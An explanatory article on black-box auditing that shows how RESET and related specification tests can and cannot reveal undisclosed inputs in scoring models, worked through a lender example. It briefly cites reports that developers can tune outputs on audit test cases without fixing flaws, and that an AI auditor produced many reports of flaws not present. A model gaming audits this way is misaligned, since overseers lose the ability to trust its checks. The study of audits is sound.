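# Specification tests for finding undisclosed inputs in a black-box model, and what they cannot show from outputs alone

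## Declared inputs, undisclosed inputs and what an auditor can see

A specification test checks statistically whether a stated formula, with stated variables, fits a set of data. Econometricians developed these tests for regressions, equations that relate, for example, wages to schooling. An equation that omits a relevant variable or has the wrong shape can give misleading estimates, and specification tests are meant to detect these errors. The best known is RESET, the regression equation specification error test, which James Ramsey published in 1969.

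Software that scores, prices or decides raises a similar problem. A lender, insurer or public agency deploys a model and publishes a list of its inputs, and an outside auditor wants to know whether the list is complete. The auditor cannot read the program and sees only some of its inputs and outputs. An input missing from the published list has the same algebraic form as a variable missing from a regression, so the econometricians' tests are worth trying here.

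In an Austrian dispute, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information she received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal treated her as not creditworthy. The Viennese court hearing her case saw clear signs that the company's account was contrary to the facts. The contradiction alone does not show whether Dun & Bradstreet used data it had not mentioned, weighted the mentioned data unequally, or showed her a different profile from the one it made for the operator.

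### The model and a running example

Write the deployed model as Y = f(X, Z). Y is the output. X stands for the declared inputs, the variables that the documentation lists. Z stands for undisclosed inputs, variables that change the output and are absent from the documentation. The list is complete if, at every value of X, the output stays the same whatever Z is:

f(x, z) = f(x, z′) for all x, z and z′.

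One pair of values of Z that gives different outputs at the same x makes the list incomplete.

Suppose a lender documents its credit score as S = 50 + 10X, where X is the applicant's income minus the average income, divided by the standard deviation of income. X has mean 0 and variance 1, and is normally distributed. An applicant with an average income should score 50, and one whose income is one standard deviation higher should score 60.

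The program in fact computes S = 50 + 10X + 5Z, where Z is an index of the applicant's neighbourhood with mean 0 and variance 1. Two applicants with average incomes score 55 and 45 if their neighbourhoods have Z = 1 and Z = −1. With a pass mark of 50, the lender accepts the first and refuses the second. If neighbourhood and income are unrelated, the variance of the scores is 100 + 25 = 125, and the hidden index accounts for a fifth of it. The example does not specify how Z relates to X, because much of what follows depends on that relationship.

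### Four things that resemble an undisclosed input

The lender might use income alone and still depart from its formula, by rescaling income nonlinearly, capping it or adding a jump at some threshold. This is an undisclosed transformation of a declared input. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, built such cases. They trained models on 25 clinical variables from a large stroke trial and planted flaws in copies of those models, for instance a sudden jump in predicted risk above a certain age or blood pressure. Each flaw was a function of the same 25 variables, so a list of those variables would have been a complete list of inputs for every flawed copy.

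A declared input can also stand in for something else, as a postcode can stand in for wealth. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) covers how to check that a model no longer uses a variable it was supposed to forget. It counts a variable as still influential if changing it moves the output, either directly or through mediators, the variables in between. An undisclosed input, as the term is used here, must affect the output directly. If neighbourhood affects people's incomes and only income enters the score, then neighbourhood makes no difference at a fixed income, and the list of declared inputs is complete. There may be good reason to object to such a model, but the objection is to the information about neighbourhood that income carries. A declared "affordability index" that the company itself computes from, say, browsing history is a harder case. The list is literally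 true, but an auditor who knows only the index cannot test what went into it.

Some programs draw random numbers to break ties or to try out a new price on a few customers, and language models do so routinely. One prompt can therefore properly yield different answers, so some tests compare whole distributions of outputs. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking which model an AI provider really runs, describes such tests and contrasts them with checks that fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates its draws. A random draw is formally a kind of Z, but it carries no information about the applicant.

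The fourth lookalike is a change of model version. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that language model providers may modify their models for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice. The model's name may also stay the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) studies drift behind an interface that keeps the same dated model label. An auditor who pools cases from before and after an update can find two applicants with identical inputs and different scores, although each version used only the declared inputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correct audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

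The lender's score can illustrate all of these.

| What the program does | Score | Is "income" a complete list? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a hidden neighbourhood index | 50 + 10X + 5Z | No |
| Bends the income scale | 50 + 10X + 5(X² − 1)/√2 | Yes, though the formula is wrong |
| Uses income, which itself reflects neighbourhood | 50 + 10X | Yes |
| Adds a fresh random draw R (mean 0, variance 1) | 50 + 10X + 5R | Yes, apart from the draw |
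| Changes version halfway through the records | 45 + 10X, then 55 + 10X | Yes, for each version |

The documented formula is exactly right in the third row. In each of the other four, the differences between the actual scores and the formula's have a mean of 0 points and a standard deviation of 5, so an auditor can't infer the cause from the size of the differences.

### How specific the documentation is

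Documentation can be a public description, a regulatory filing, a notice to a refused applicant or the answer to an access request. It varies in how much it commits the company to. A bare list ("the score uses income") rules out other variables but allows any function of income. A description of the function's shape commits the company further, for example to a score that rises with income in a straight line, or to factors that add up with equal weights. A formula with coefficients, such as S = 50 + 10X, fixes every score in advance.

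Current law seldom gives the public a complete list of a model's inputs. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, but the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page directs it to national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess products before sale. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page says the documentation must cover the system's general logic, the relevance of its parameters and, "as appropriate", specifications on input data. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date for the Annex III uses as 2 August 2026. The European Commission's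 *Article 86* also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has read it as giving a person the right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" that lets her understand which of her data the company used. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the material to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons, and *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires them to match the factors actually scored. The bureau's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew two circulars on these notices in May 2025, one of them about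 complex algorithms, but the commentary remains.

The documents these duties produce vary widely in how useful they are to an auditor. An American notice gives less than a full list of inputs. According to the CFPB commentary, disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted. A lender can properly leave out an input that did little harm to that applicant, so the omission is not evidence of concealment.

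In the Austrian case, the expert whom the Viennese court appointed asked for far more: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the customer received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check the account. Together, these amount to a formula with coefficients and the data to test it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, however, held that merely communicating a complex formula would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, and suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This may well be more useful to her, but it gives an auditor less to test, because a statement about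 one person's score leaves the rest of the formula unstated and therefore hard to contradict.

### Three kinds of access

Recorded data are past cases, not chosen by the auditor, with their outputs and some or all of the declared inputs. ProPublica, an American news organisation, used records obtained through a public records request to examine COMPAS, a proprietary crime-risk model (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025, *Access Denied*). Records often lack some of the declared inputs, and a missing one looks to the auditor like an input the company never declared. In simulated audits of models for reoffending and public health insurance coverage, Zaccour and colleagues removed features from the auditor's data one by one. Removing weak predictors hardly mattered, but the auditor could be misled when a single important one was missing. The researchers were measuring disparities between racial groups,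 which is a simpler task than looking for hidden inputs.

An auditor with query access chooses the inputs she submits and sees only the outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access and distinguish it from white-box access to the system's inner workings and from "outside-the-box" access to code, training data and internal documents. Because she chooses the inputs, the auditor can run experiments, such as changing one input while holding the others fixed or submitting the same case twice.

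The stroke models show how much queries can reveal when every input is declared. Liu and Yang had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, audit 32 of them through a tool that returned only predictions. It wrote formulas to imitate the models, and these surrogates reproduced on average 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for this task by people who knew the three kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws.

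Queries may reveal less about a deployed system than about that tool, which passed on exactly the variables the auditor entered. A deployed system can also receive context fields she did not enter, such as account, device, location or time. If the lender reads the neighbourhood from her account and her own Z is 1, all her queries return 55 + 10X, a perfect straight line in income. Casper and colleagues add that developers who know about the tests can deliberately adjust the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing its flaws.

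An auditor with the least access sees only outputs, such as a list of scores or a table of decisions. This can be enough for some purposes. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared the decisions of a childcare-allowance fraud model across gender groups, using only tables of its right and wrong classifications. Zaccour and colleagues report that the comparison served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. Such tables reveal little about whether a list of inputs is complete. If Z is unrelated to income, the lender's scores alone would show a variance of 125 where the documented formula implies 100, but this contradicts the formula only if the applicants' incomes really have variance 1. A list of inputs without a formula implies no particular variance.

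Under each kind of access, what an auditor can detect also depends on how detailed the output is. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes auditors who see only a yes-or-no decision from those who see a score or a logit, the unbounded number that a classifier converts into a probability. If an applicant's documented score is 65 and the pass mark is 50, any neighbourhood index above −3 leaves the decision unchanged. An auditor who sees only decisions will therefore almost never detect the index from applicants like this one.

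### Regression and tests in brief

A regression fits a formula to a set of cases. The analyst chooses the formula's shape, such as a line, a curve or a step, which is called its functional form. For a straight line, a + bX, the usual method is to choose the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual is the actual output minus the predicted one. If the lender's documented formula predicts a score of 60 for an applicant with X = 1 and the actual score is 63, the residual is 3.

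What a regression estimates is the conditional mean, written E(Y|X), the average output among cases with the same declared inputs. In the running example,

E(S|X) = 50 + 10X + 5E(Z|X).

The hidden index enters this average only through E(Z|X), the average neighbourhood index among applicants with a given income.

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement being tested. Here that is the documented description or something that follows from it. The auditor computes a number from the data and rejects the hypothesis if the number falls far outside the range expected when the hypothesis is true. The size of the test is how often it rejects a true description. Analysts commonly set it at 5%, so about five of every 100 truthful companies would be falsely accused. Power is how often the test rejects when the description is false. A test with 30% power against a particular hidden input misses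 it in about seven audits out of ten, so a pass proves little unless the auditor knows the power.

Both kinds of error are easy to find in practice. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, one model had a true disparity of −0.07 between two groups, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a disparity against the wrong group. False alarms become more common when an auditor reports everything she notices. The language model in the stroke study also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something present in the model but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something not found in the model.

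### Why a program has no error term

An economist who relates wages to schooling might write wage = a + b × schooling + u. The error term u includes ability, luck, misreported wages and everything else the equation leaves out. She expects residuals even if the equation is right, and she uses a specification test to check them for patterns that a correct equation would not leave.

A deterministic program has no such term. The same inputs always give the same output, so if S = 50 + 10X fully describes the program, the residual is zero for every applicant, not merely on average. Someone with the code could find the cause of any nonzero residual. This makes some descriptions easy to refute. An applicant with X = 1 and a score of 63 contradicts the lender's formula, which gives 60. If the company claims only that the score is a linear function of k inputs and gives no coefficients, k + 1 suitably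 varied cases determine the coefficients, and one further case that does not fit them contradicts the claim. A bare list of inputs can be refuted only by two cases that agree on every declared input but differ in output.

All three refutations assume exact inputs, a single model version and no random draws. If the lender reports whole points, rounding can account for gaps of up to half a point. With a normally distributed Z, the hidden index would still produce a larger gap for more than four applicants in five.

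A residual may also come from the auditor's own formula. Every input to the stroke models was declared, yet the surrogates in Liu and Yang missed 2.4% of the variation on average, and about 6% for the neural networks, because sums of simple terms only approximate such models. An auditor who has only a list of declared inputs must build a surrogate of this kind, and she cannot assume that what it misses comes from a hidden input. She would not need a surrogate if she had a matched pair, but exact incomes seldom repeat in recorded data, let alone whole sets of declared inputs. Without such pairs, she has to compare averages, as economists do.

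## How Ramsey's RESET works and what it assumes about the data

RESET uses two regressions to compare averages and needs no matched pairs. Ramsey developed it in his 1968 doctoral thesis. Ramsey (1969), in *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis*, considered four errors: omitted variables, a wrong functional form, unequal error variance, and simultaneity, where the output also affects an input. He showed that several of these errors leave residuals that are still normally distributed but no longer have a mean of zero. The errors of a correct equation average zero at every combination of inputs. RESET looks for residuals that average above zero for some combinations and below zero for others, which a wrong equation can produce.

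### The procedure

The auditor starts with n cases, each with an output Y and k declared inputs X₁ to Xₖ.

1. She fits the linear regression Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + bₖXₖ and adds up the squared residuals. The sum is SSR restricted, because this regression leaves out the terms that step 3 adds.
2. She saves the fitted value Ŷ for each case, which is the output that the regression predicts.
3. She fits the regression again with the square and cube of the fitted values as extra terms: Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + bₖXₖ + d₁Ŷ² + d₂Ŷ³. The new sum of squared residuals is SSR unrestricted.
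4. She computes

F = ((SSR restricted − SSR unrestricted)/q) / (SSR unrestricted/(n − k − q − 1)).

Here q is the number of added terms, two in this case, and the final 1 stands for the intercept b₀. The numerator is the improvement in fit per added term. The denominator estimates the variance of the remaining scatter.

Adding even an irrelevant term improves the fit a little, so the auditor needs to know how much improvement to expect by chance. If the linear formula is right and the data meet the assumptions discussed below, F follows a known distribution and averages about 1. She rejects the formula if F is so large that chance alone would produce a value that high in less than 5% of samples.

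The square of a fitted value contains many terms at once. With two inputs,

Ŷ² = (b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂)² = b₀² + 2b₀b₁X₁ + 2b₀b₂X₂ + b₁²X₁² + b₂²X₂² + 2b₁b₂X₁X₂.

The first three terms on the right are already in the regression. The other three are the squares of both inputs and their interaction, X₁X₂. The cube adds third-order terms in the same way. The number of these terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. Castle and Hendry (2010), in *A Low-Dimension Portmanteau Test for Non-linearity*, count 55 quadratic and 220 cubic terms for ten inputs. RESET adds only two terms, whereas an auditor with 200 cases could not fit a regression with all 275.

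The drawback is that Ŷ² combines the squares and the interaction in fixed proportions, which depend on the coefficients from step 1. Suppose a program's score gives equal weight to income X₁ and savings X₂ and also adds X₁² − X₂², where X₁ and X₂ are standardised, normally distributed and independent. Among applicants with the same fitted value, the added term averages zero, so no power of the fitted value can detect it, even though the linear formula is wrong.

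### House prices in levels and in logarithms

A standard example comes from Jeffrey Wooldridge's textbook *Introductory Econometrics*. It uses 88 houses and explains price by lot size, floor area and number of bedrooms. An online tutorial, *More on Specification and Data Issues*, gives the sums of squared residuals for the linear equation: 300,724 without the added terms and 269,984 with them. There are 88 − 3 − 2 − 1 = 82 degrees of freedom, so

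F = (30,740/2) / (269,984/82) = 15,370/3,292 = 4.67.

The slides *Regression Specification Error Test* give the 5% critical value as 3.11. The p-value, the probability of an F at least this large if the equation is right, is 0.012. The textbook's second equation, which replaces price, lot size and floor area with their logarithms, gives F = 2.57 and p = 0.083.

An auditor can conclude from the first result that the average price is not a linear function of these three variables, provided that the data meet the test's other assumptions. She cannot conclude that a variable is missing, because the second equation passes at the 5% level with the same three variables in a different functional form. Yu points out in lecture slides, also called *More on Specification and Data Issues*, that RESET gives little guidance on where an error comes from. A plot of the residuals may help more, since a jump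 at some threshold looks different from a gentle curve. The American standards institute's handbook page *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* recommends such tests to supplement residual plots when the plots leave doubt.

The logarithmic equation's pass supports even less. An auditor who tests at 10% would reject that equation too. Neither equation includes a house's location or condition, which surely affect its price, so the pass is no evidence that the list of three variables is complete. The second formula was also tried because the first one failed, and *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) warns that choosing a model this way invalidates later checks on its residuals. A company could likewise try formulas on its own records until one passed, then publish that one.

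The rejection would be evidence against an automated valuation service's published documentation if it described a linear formula in these three variables, but not if it only listed the variables.

### Other versions of the test

The user can choose which terms to add. The function described in R Documentation's *RESET Test* adds the square and cube of the fitted values by default. It can instead use powers of the inputs, or of their first principal component, the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most. Thursby and Schmidt proposed using powers of the inputs in 1977. Their simulations favoured squares, cubes and fourth powers, according to Castle and Hendry. With ten inputs, this adds 30 terms. This version would detect X₁² − X₂² in the example above. But it leaves out interactions, so with the same two inputs it would miss an added X₁X₂, which the ordinary version would detect.

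Kmenta and Sedo (1993) describe various specification tests as RESET-type tests that differ only in the variables they add. They also report that, in simulations by Thursby, procedures meant to detect a wide range of errors generally did not perform well across that range. *The small sample properties of the reset test* (2002) compares seven versions of the statistic by simulation. An F version stayed closest to the intended size, while common alternatives performed poorly even with a single equation.

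Many systems return a yes-or-no decision instead of a score, and a straight line models such decisions poorly. The usual models set the probability of approval to G(b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + bₖXₖ), where G is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. G is the logistic curve in a logit model and the cumulative normal distribution in a probit model. The sum inside G is called the index, and RESET adds powers of the fitted index to that sum.

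*Alternative Versions of the RESET Test for Binary Response Index Models* (Ramalho and Ramalho, 2012) compares versions with one to five added powers. Ramalho and Ramalho simulated 10,000 samples for each setting, mostly of 500 or 5,000 cases. When the model was correct, adding the square alone, or the square and the cube, gave rejection rates close to 5% in most settings. Versions with three or more added powers often had rates far from 5%. Several still rejected too often at 5,000 cases, and some of the longest needed about 50,000 cases to get close to 5%. The version with the square and the cube detected every kind of error more often than the longer versions did, except mismeasured inputs. The version with only the square detected errors most often in many settings and least often in others. Ramalho and Ramalho see no reason to add more than two terms.

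### How an audit sample can violate the assumptions

The F distribution requires independent cases. Audit records may contain the same person many times, for instance because a lender rescores its customers every month. If someone copied every sale in the house data once, both sums of squared residuals would double and the degrees of freedom would rise from 82 to 170. F for the logarithmic equation would rise from 2.57 to 5.32, and its p-value would fall from 0.083 to 0.006, though the copies contain no new information. Dependence can also be harder to see, as when many applicants come from one neighbourhood and share the same hidden index. The statistical software PanelBox handles repeated records with cluster-robust standard errors, which allow cases from the same person or firm to be correlated.

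Standard RESET also assumes that the errors have the same variance at every value of the inputs. Suppose the lender adds a random draw R, with mean 0 and variance 1, to its scores and scales the draw by income: S = 50 + 10X + 5XR. The average score at each income is still 50 + 10X, so the linear formula for the average is right. But the scatter is widest at very high and very low incomes, and these cases also most affect the coefficients on the square and cube. In large samples, a standard RESET at the 5% level would reject this correct formula about 60% of the time.

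Long and Trivedi (1992), in *Some Specification Tests for the Linear Regression Model*, found the same problem in simulations with 25 to 1,000 cases. Mildly unequal variance had little effect. When the variance was strongly unequal, standard RESET rejected correct equations too often, especially in larger samples. Skewed errors caused only slightly too many rejections.

The remedy is a robust test, which estimates the scatter separately in different parts of the data. One version, the Wald test, fits the larger regression and checks the added coefficients. In Long and Trivedi's simulations, it still rejected correct equations too often at 1,000 cases. They recommend another version, the Lagrange multiplier test, which checks whether the residuals of the smaller regression are correlated with the added terms. It had a reasonable size from about 50 cases, even with strongly unequal variance.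 However, Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2025) warn in *Valid Heteroskedasticity Robust Testing* that the usual critical values for robust tests often lead to severe errors in size, and that existing adjustments, including resampling methods, can too.

Errors in the declared inputs are perhaps the most serious problem for an auditor, because she often gets her data from a source other than the program. She might have the income from an applicant's tax return, while the lender used the income from the application form. Yu gives the standard result that random errors in one input, X, shrink its estimated slope by the factor Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(e)), where e is the recording error.

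Suppose the lender's score really is 50 + 10X, but the auditor's income figures contain errors with variance 0.25. She will estimate a slope of 10/1.25 = 8 instead of 10, and her residuals will have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, almost as much as the hidden neighbourhood index would leave. If incomes and errors are both normally distributed, the relationship stays straight, so there is no curvature for RESET to detect. But if she compares her slope with the documented one, she would wrongly accuse the lender.

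Other recording errors make the relationship between the recorded inputs and the score curved. If the records cap incomes at one standard deviation above the average while the program uses the full figure, applicants at the cap have an average score of about 65, where the formula gives 60. RESET can then reject a truthful description. With several inputs, errors in one also bias the coefficients of the others. In Ramalho and Ramalho's simulations of yes/no outcomes, RESET with two or more added terms detected mismeasured inputs more often than a test designed to detect them. This sensitivity is useful to a statistician, but an auditor could mistake a fault in her own data for a fault in the documentation. She should therefore try to obtain the values that the program received.

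RESET's last assumption is that cases were not selected by their output. Selection on the declared inputs does no harm if the formula is right, because a sample with too many high earners still lies around the same line. But suppose scores follow 50 + 10X + 5R, where R is a normally distributed random draw, and the auditor receives only the files of accepted applicants, who scored at least 50. People with low incomes then appear in the files only if their draws were high.

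| Income X | Average score, all applicants | Average score, accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 | 51.9 |
| 0 | 50 | 54.0 |
| 1 | 60 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 70 | 70.0 |

If the sample contains mostly applicants with good outcomes, the straight line becomes a curve, and with enough cases RESET will reject a formula that is correct on average for all applicants. Complaints to a regulator have the opposite selection, since most come from people with bad outcomes. The curve appears only because the scores scatter around the line. If S = 50 + 10X held exactly, every subset of applicants would lie on the line.

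An auditor studying yes/no outputs may deliberately collect equal numbers of approvals and refusals from a lender that approves nine applicants in ten. Ramalho and Ramalho point out that such sampling distorts most models, including the probit, but only shifts the intercept of a logit. RESET can detect this distortion, in which case the test would reject the auditor's model because of how she sampled the data.

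### The F statistic when the program is deterministic

The denominator of the F statistic measures the scatter of the residuals. A deterministic program adds no random scatter, so how to interpret F depends on what produces the residuals.

If the program computes exactly 50 + 10X and the auditor has exact data, both sums of squared residuals are zero, so F is 0/0. Software may still print a number because of rounding error, but that number is meaningless. The auditor doesn't need a test here, since she can see that every case lies on the line.

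Rounding scores to whole points leaves residuals with a variance of about 1/12. As long as scores spread over many points, these residuals behave much like small random errors, and the F distribution is roughly right. But their small variance also makes the denominator of F small, so the test is extremely sensitive. Suppose the lender bends the income scale so slightly that scores move by a standard deviation of 0.05 points. With 1,000 cases, F would average about 16, and RESET would reject almost every time. The rejection would be correct, but the departure is too small to matter to most applicants, so an auditor should report its size along with the p-value.

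When the formula has the wrong shape, the denominator of F contains whatever part of the error the added terms cannot fit. If the program adds a multiple of X², the second regression fits exactly, its residuals are zero and F is infinite. If the lender instead adds 5 points for everyone with an income above X = 1, a cubic curve fits the jump only roughly, and F is about 30 with 100 cases and about 320 with 1,000. This program has no hidden input and no randomness. F grows with the number of cases because each new case adds more of the same error in shape.

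Buja and colleagues analyse the general case, in which the true relationship is curved and the inputs vary from sample to sample. The fitted line then varies too, even if the output contains no noise. The residuals are a fixed function of the inputs, so their variance may differ across inputs, and the standard F distribution no longer applies. Robust standard errors remain valid in large samples. They also note that a straight line fits better over a narrow range of inputs. If nobody in the auditor's sample earned more than X = 1, the line would fit perfectly and the auditor would not see the jump.

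A hidden input takes the place of the economist's error term, so the residual in the running example is 5Z. If the neighbourhood index Z is normally distributed and independent of income, and applicants' indices are independent of one another, the residuals satisfy every assumption above. F then has exactly its textbook distribution, and RESET rejects in 5% of samples, the same rate as for a truthful description of an average.

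The denominator of F is more informative than F itself in this case. It is about 25, roughly 300 times the 1/12 that rounding alone would produce. If the company has documented a deterministic linear score in whole points, a denominator this large contradicts the documentation, whatever the value of F. The auditor still has to rule out errors in her own data, because the misrecorded incomes described earlier would produce a denominator of about 20.

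When a program reports only decisions, they can hide the scatter caused by an undisclosed input. With a pass mark of 50, the documented rule approves everyone with at least an average income and refuses everyone else. The real program approves an applicant if 10X + 5Z is at least 0. If Z is standard normal and independent of income, the probability of approval at a given income is Φ(2X), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is exactly a probit model with income as its only input. RESET applied to that probit would find nothing wrong, because a probit allows for random scatter around the pass mark. The individual decisions still contradict the documentation, because at half a standard deviation below the average income, the program approves about 16% of applicants and the documented rule would refuse them all.

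## When RESET notices a missing input and when it cannot

RESET could not detect the neighbourhood index when the index was independent of income. Many inputs that a lender might leave off its list do vary with income, and RESET's power to detect them depends on whether that relationship is curved. The test can therefore miss an undisclosed input that correlates strongly with income and detect one that is uncorrelated with it.

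The statistical programs Stata and R describe RESET differently. In Stata output that Uenohara (2004) posted to a users' mailing list, the null hypothesis is "model has no omitted variables". R Documentation calls RESET a test "for functional form". Uenohara regressed car prices on fuel economy, weight and whether the car was foreign, and the test gave F = 15.31 and a p-value that rounded to zero. Someone who took Stata's label literally might look for a missing variable such as engine size, but the only omitted variables the test checked for were powers of the fitted price.

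### Wooldridge's argument

Wooldridge (2011), in *Interpretation RESET-Test*, argues that RESET tests only functional form and that users should not expect it to have systematic power against omitted variables. His argument has two premises. The first is that the output is linear in the declared and the undisclosed input:

E(Y|X, Z) = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Z.

The second is that the average of the undisclosed input at each value of the declared input also follows a straight line:

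E(Z|X) = a₀ + a₁X.

An auditor who does not have Z can estimate only the average output at each value of X. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

E(Y|X) = (b₀ + b₂a₀) + (b₁ + b₂a₁)X.

This is again a straight line. Once the regression includes X, no square, cube or other function of X improves the prediction of the average output. The true coefficients on RESET's added terms are therefore zero, just as they would be if Z had no effect. In large samples the test's power equals its size, so at the 5% level it rejects in 5% of samples, and collecting more cases does not raise that rate.

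The missing input does change the slope, from b₁ to b₁ + b₂a₁. Econometricians call the difference, b₂a₁, omitted-variable bias. With several declared inputs, each coefficient shifts by b₂ times that input's coefficient in a regression of Z on all of them. This bias is a serious error for an economist estimating how schooling affects wages, but a specification test may miss it. Spanos (2015) distinguishes statistical inadequacies, which make the actual error rates of tests differ from the nominal ones, from substantive inadequacies, which are failures to describe the real process. Under Wooldridge's premises, a regression without Z can be statistically adequate and still give the wrong effect of X. If the company has published b₁, an auditor can look for the bias by comparing b₁ with the slope she estimates.

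The second premise holds in several common situations. It holds if Z is independent of X, since the average of Z is then the same at every value of X, or if X and Z are jointly normal. It also holds if the only declared input is a yes-or-no variable, because a straight line can always pass through two averages. RESET cannot run in that last case, because the fitted value takes only two values and its square adds nothing new to the regression.

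The premise fails if Z has a fixed range, X does not, and the average of Z changes with X. This can happen with a hidden yes-or-no input, such as whether an applicant lives in a certain district. The share of applicants who live there can rise with income, but it must stay between 0 and 1, so it cannot follow a straight line over all possible incomes.

Wooldridge also gives an example in which the first premise fails because the output depends on the square of Z. In such a case, a fuller list of inputs can fail RESET after an incomplete list has passed. Suppose the lender's score is 50 + 10X + 5Z + 2Z², where the neighbourhood index Z is standard normal and independent of income, X. If the documentation describes a linear score based on income alone, RESET rejects in 5% of samples. If the lender then admits to using the index but still describes the score as linear, the auditor adds Z to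 her regression, and with 1,000 cases RESET nearly always rejects. The test now detects the curvature in Z because the regression's fitted values vary with Z.

### Four versions of the lender's score

The running example did not specify how the neighbourhood index relates to income. The table shows what the auditor would find under four arrangements. In each, the documented score is 50 + 10X, with a pass mark of 50. V is a standard normal variable, independent of income.

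| What the program does | What the auditor sees | How often RESET rejects at the 5% level | Documented detail that the data contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5Z, where Z = 0.6X + 0.8V | Average of 50 + 13X, scatter of 4 points | 5% | The coefficient of 10 |
| Adds 5Z, where Z = (X² − 1)/√2 | Exactly 50 + 10X + 3.54(X² − 1) | Always | The straight line |
| Adds 5XZ, where Z is independent of X | Average of 50 + 10X, scatter that grows away from X = 0 | 5% with a robust version | The absence of scatter |
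| Adds 5Z, where Z = 0.6X + 0.8V, and reports only approvals and refusals | Approval probability of Φ(3.25X) | 5%, applied to a probit | The sharp cut at X = 0 |

**An index that rises with income.** The index Z = 0.6X + 0.8V still has variance 1, and its correlation with income is 0.6. The score is

S = 50 + 10X + 5(0.6X + 0.8V) = 50 + 13X + 4V.

An auditor with only incomes and scores sees a straight line with normal scatter around it. RESET rejects 5% of the time, whether the auditor has 100 cases or 100,000. No other test of the line's shape could do better, because the average score at each income lies on a straight line.

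An estimated slope of 13 conflicts with the documentation only because the lender published a coefficient of 10. If the lender had documented just "a linear function of income", any slope would fit that description. With 100 cases, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 0.4, so an estimate of 13 would be more than seven standard errors from the published value. Even 20 cases would usually be enough to detect the difference.

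Comparing slopes can also miss the index. If the index were independent of income, the slope would be 10, as documented, and only the scatter would reveal the index. Random recording errors in the auditor's income data can hide the bias too. If their variance were 0.3, the slope would shrink from 13 to 13/1.3 = 10, the documented figure. The residuals would then have a standard deviation of about 7.4 points, but the auditor could attribute that to errors in her own data.

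**An index that depends on the square of income.** The index might measure closeness to the city centre, with the richest and the poorest applicants both living near it. In the extreme case, Z = (X² − 1)/√2, income determines the index completely. Their correlation is still zero, because the index is equally high at both ends of the income scale. The fitted slope stays at 10, as documented, so comparing slopes does not reveal the index. RESET's squared term captures the whole departure from the line.

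A lender that ignored neighbourhoods and instead added 3.54(X² − 1) to its score would give each applicant the same score as one that used neighbourhoods. The rejection therefore shows that the documented formula is wrong, but not that a disclosure listing only "income" as an input is false.

In practice income would determine the index only in part, and RESET's power would then depend on the size of the bend relative to the scatter. With n cases and two added terms, F averages roughly

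1 + nv/(2s²),

where v is the variance of the part of the bend that the square and cube can fit, and s² is the variance of the remaining scatter. Suppose Z = 0.3(X² − 1)/√2 + 0.954V. Here v is 2.25 and s² is 22.75, so F averages about 6 with 100 cases, and RESET rejects in about three-quarters of such samples. It does so although the index is uncorrelated with income.

A more ordinary hidden input can be much harder to detect. Suppose the program adds 5 points for applicants whose neighbourhood is above average and subtracts 5 for the rest, and the underlying index is again 0.6X + 0.8V. The average adjustment at a given income is 5(2Φ(0.75X) − 1), which is about 2.7 points at X = 1 and 4.3 points at X = 2, and levels off towards 5. This curve's departure from a straight line has a standard deviation of only about 0.35 points, while individual adjustments scatter around the curve with a standard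 deviation of 4.4. RESET would reject in a little over half of samples of 1,000 and hardly ever in samples of 100, even though the hidden flag moves every applicant's score by 5 points.

**An index that multiplies income.** In S = 50 + 10X + 5XZ, the slope on income is 10 + 5Z for each applicant. The neighbourhood has no effect on the score of someone with an average income, and its effect grows as income moves away from the average. If Z is independent of income, the slopes average 10, and the average score at each income matches what the lender has documented. The variance of the scores around that average is 25X², so their standard deviation is zero at X = 0, 5 points at X = 1 and 10 points at X = 2.

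The scores have the same distribution as those of the lender that scaled a random draw by income, so standard RESET again rejects in about 60% of large samples. Although this lender is hiding an input, the rejections are mistaken because the formula for the average is correct. The robust version that Long and Trivedi recommend would bring the rate back to about 5%.

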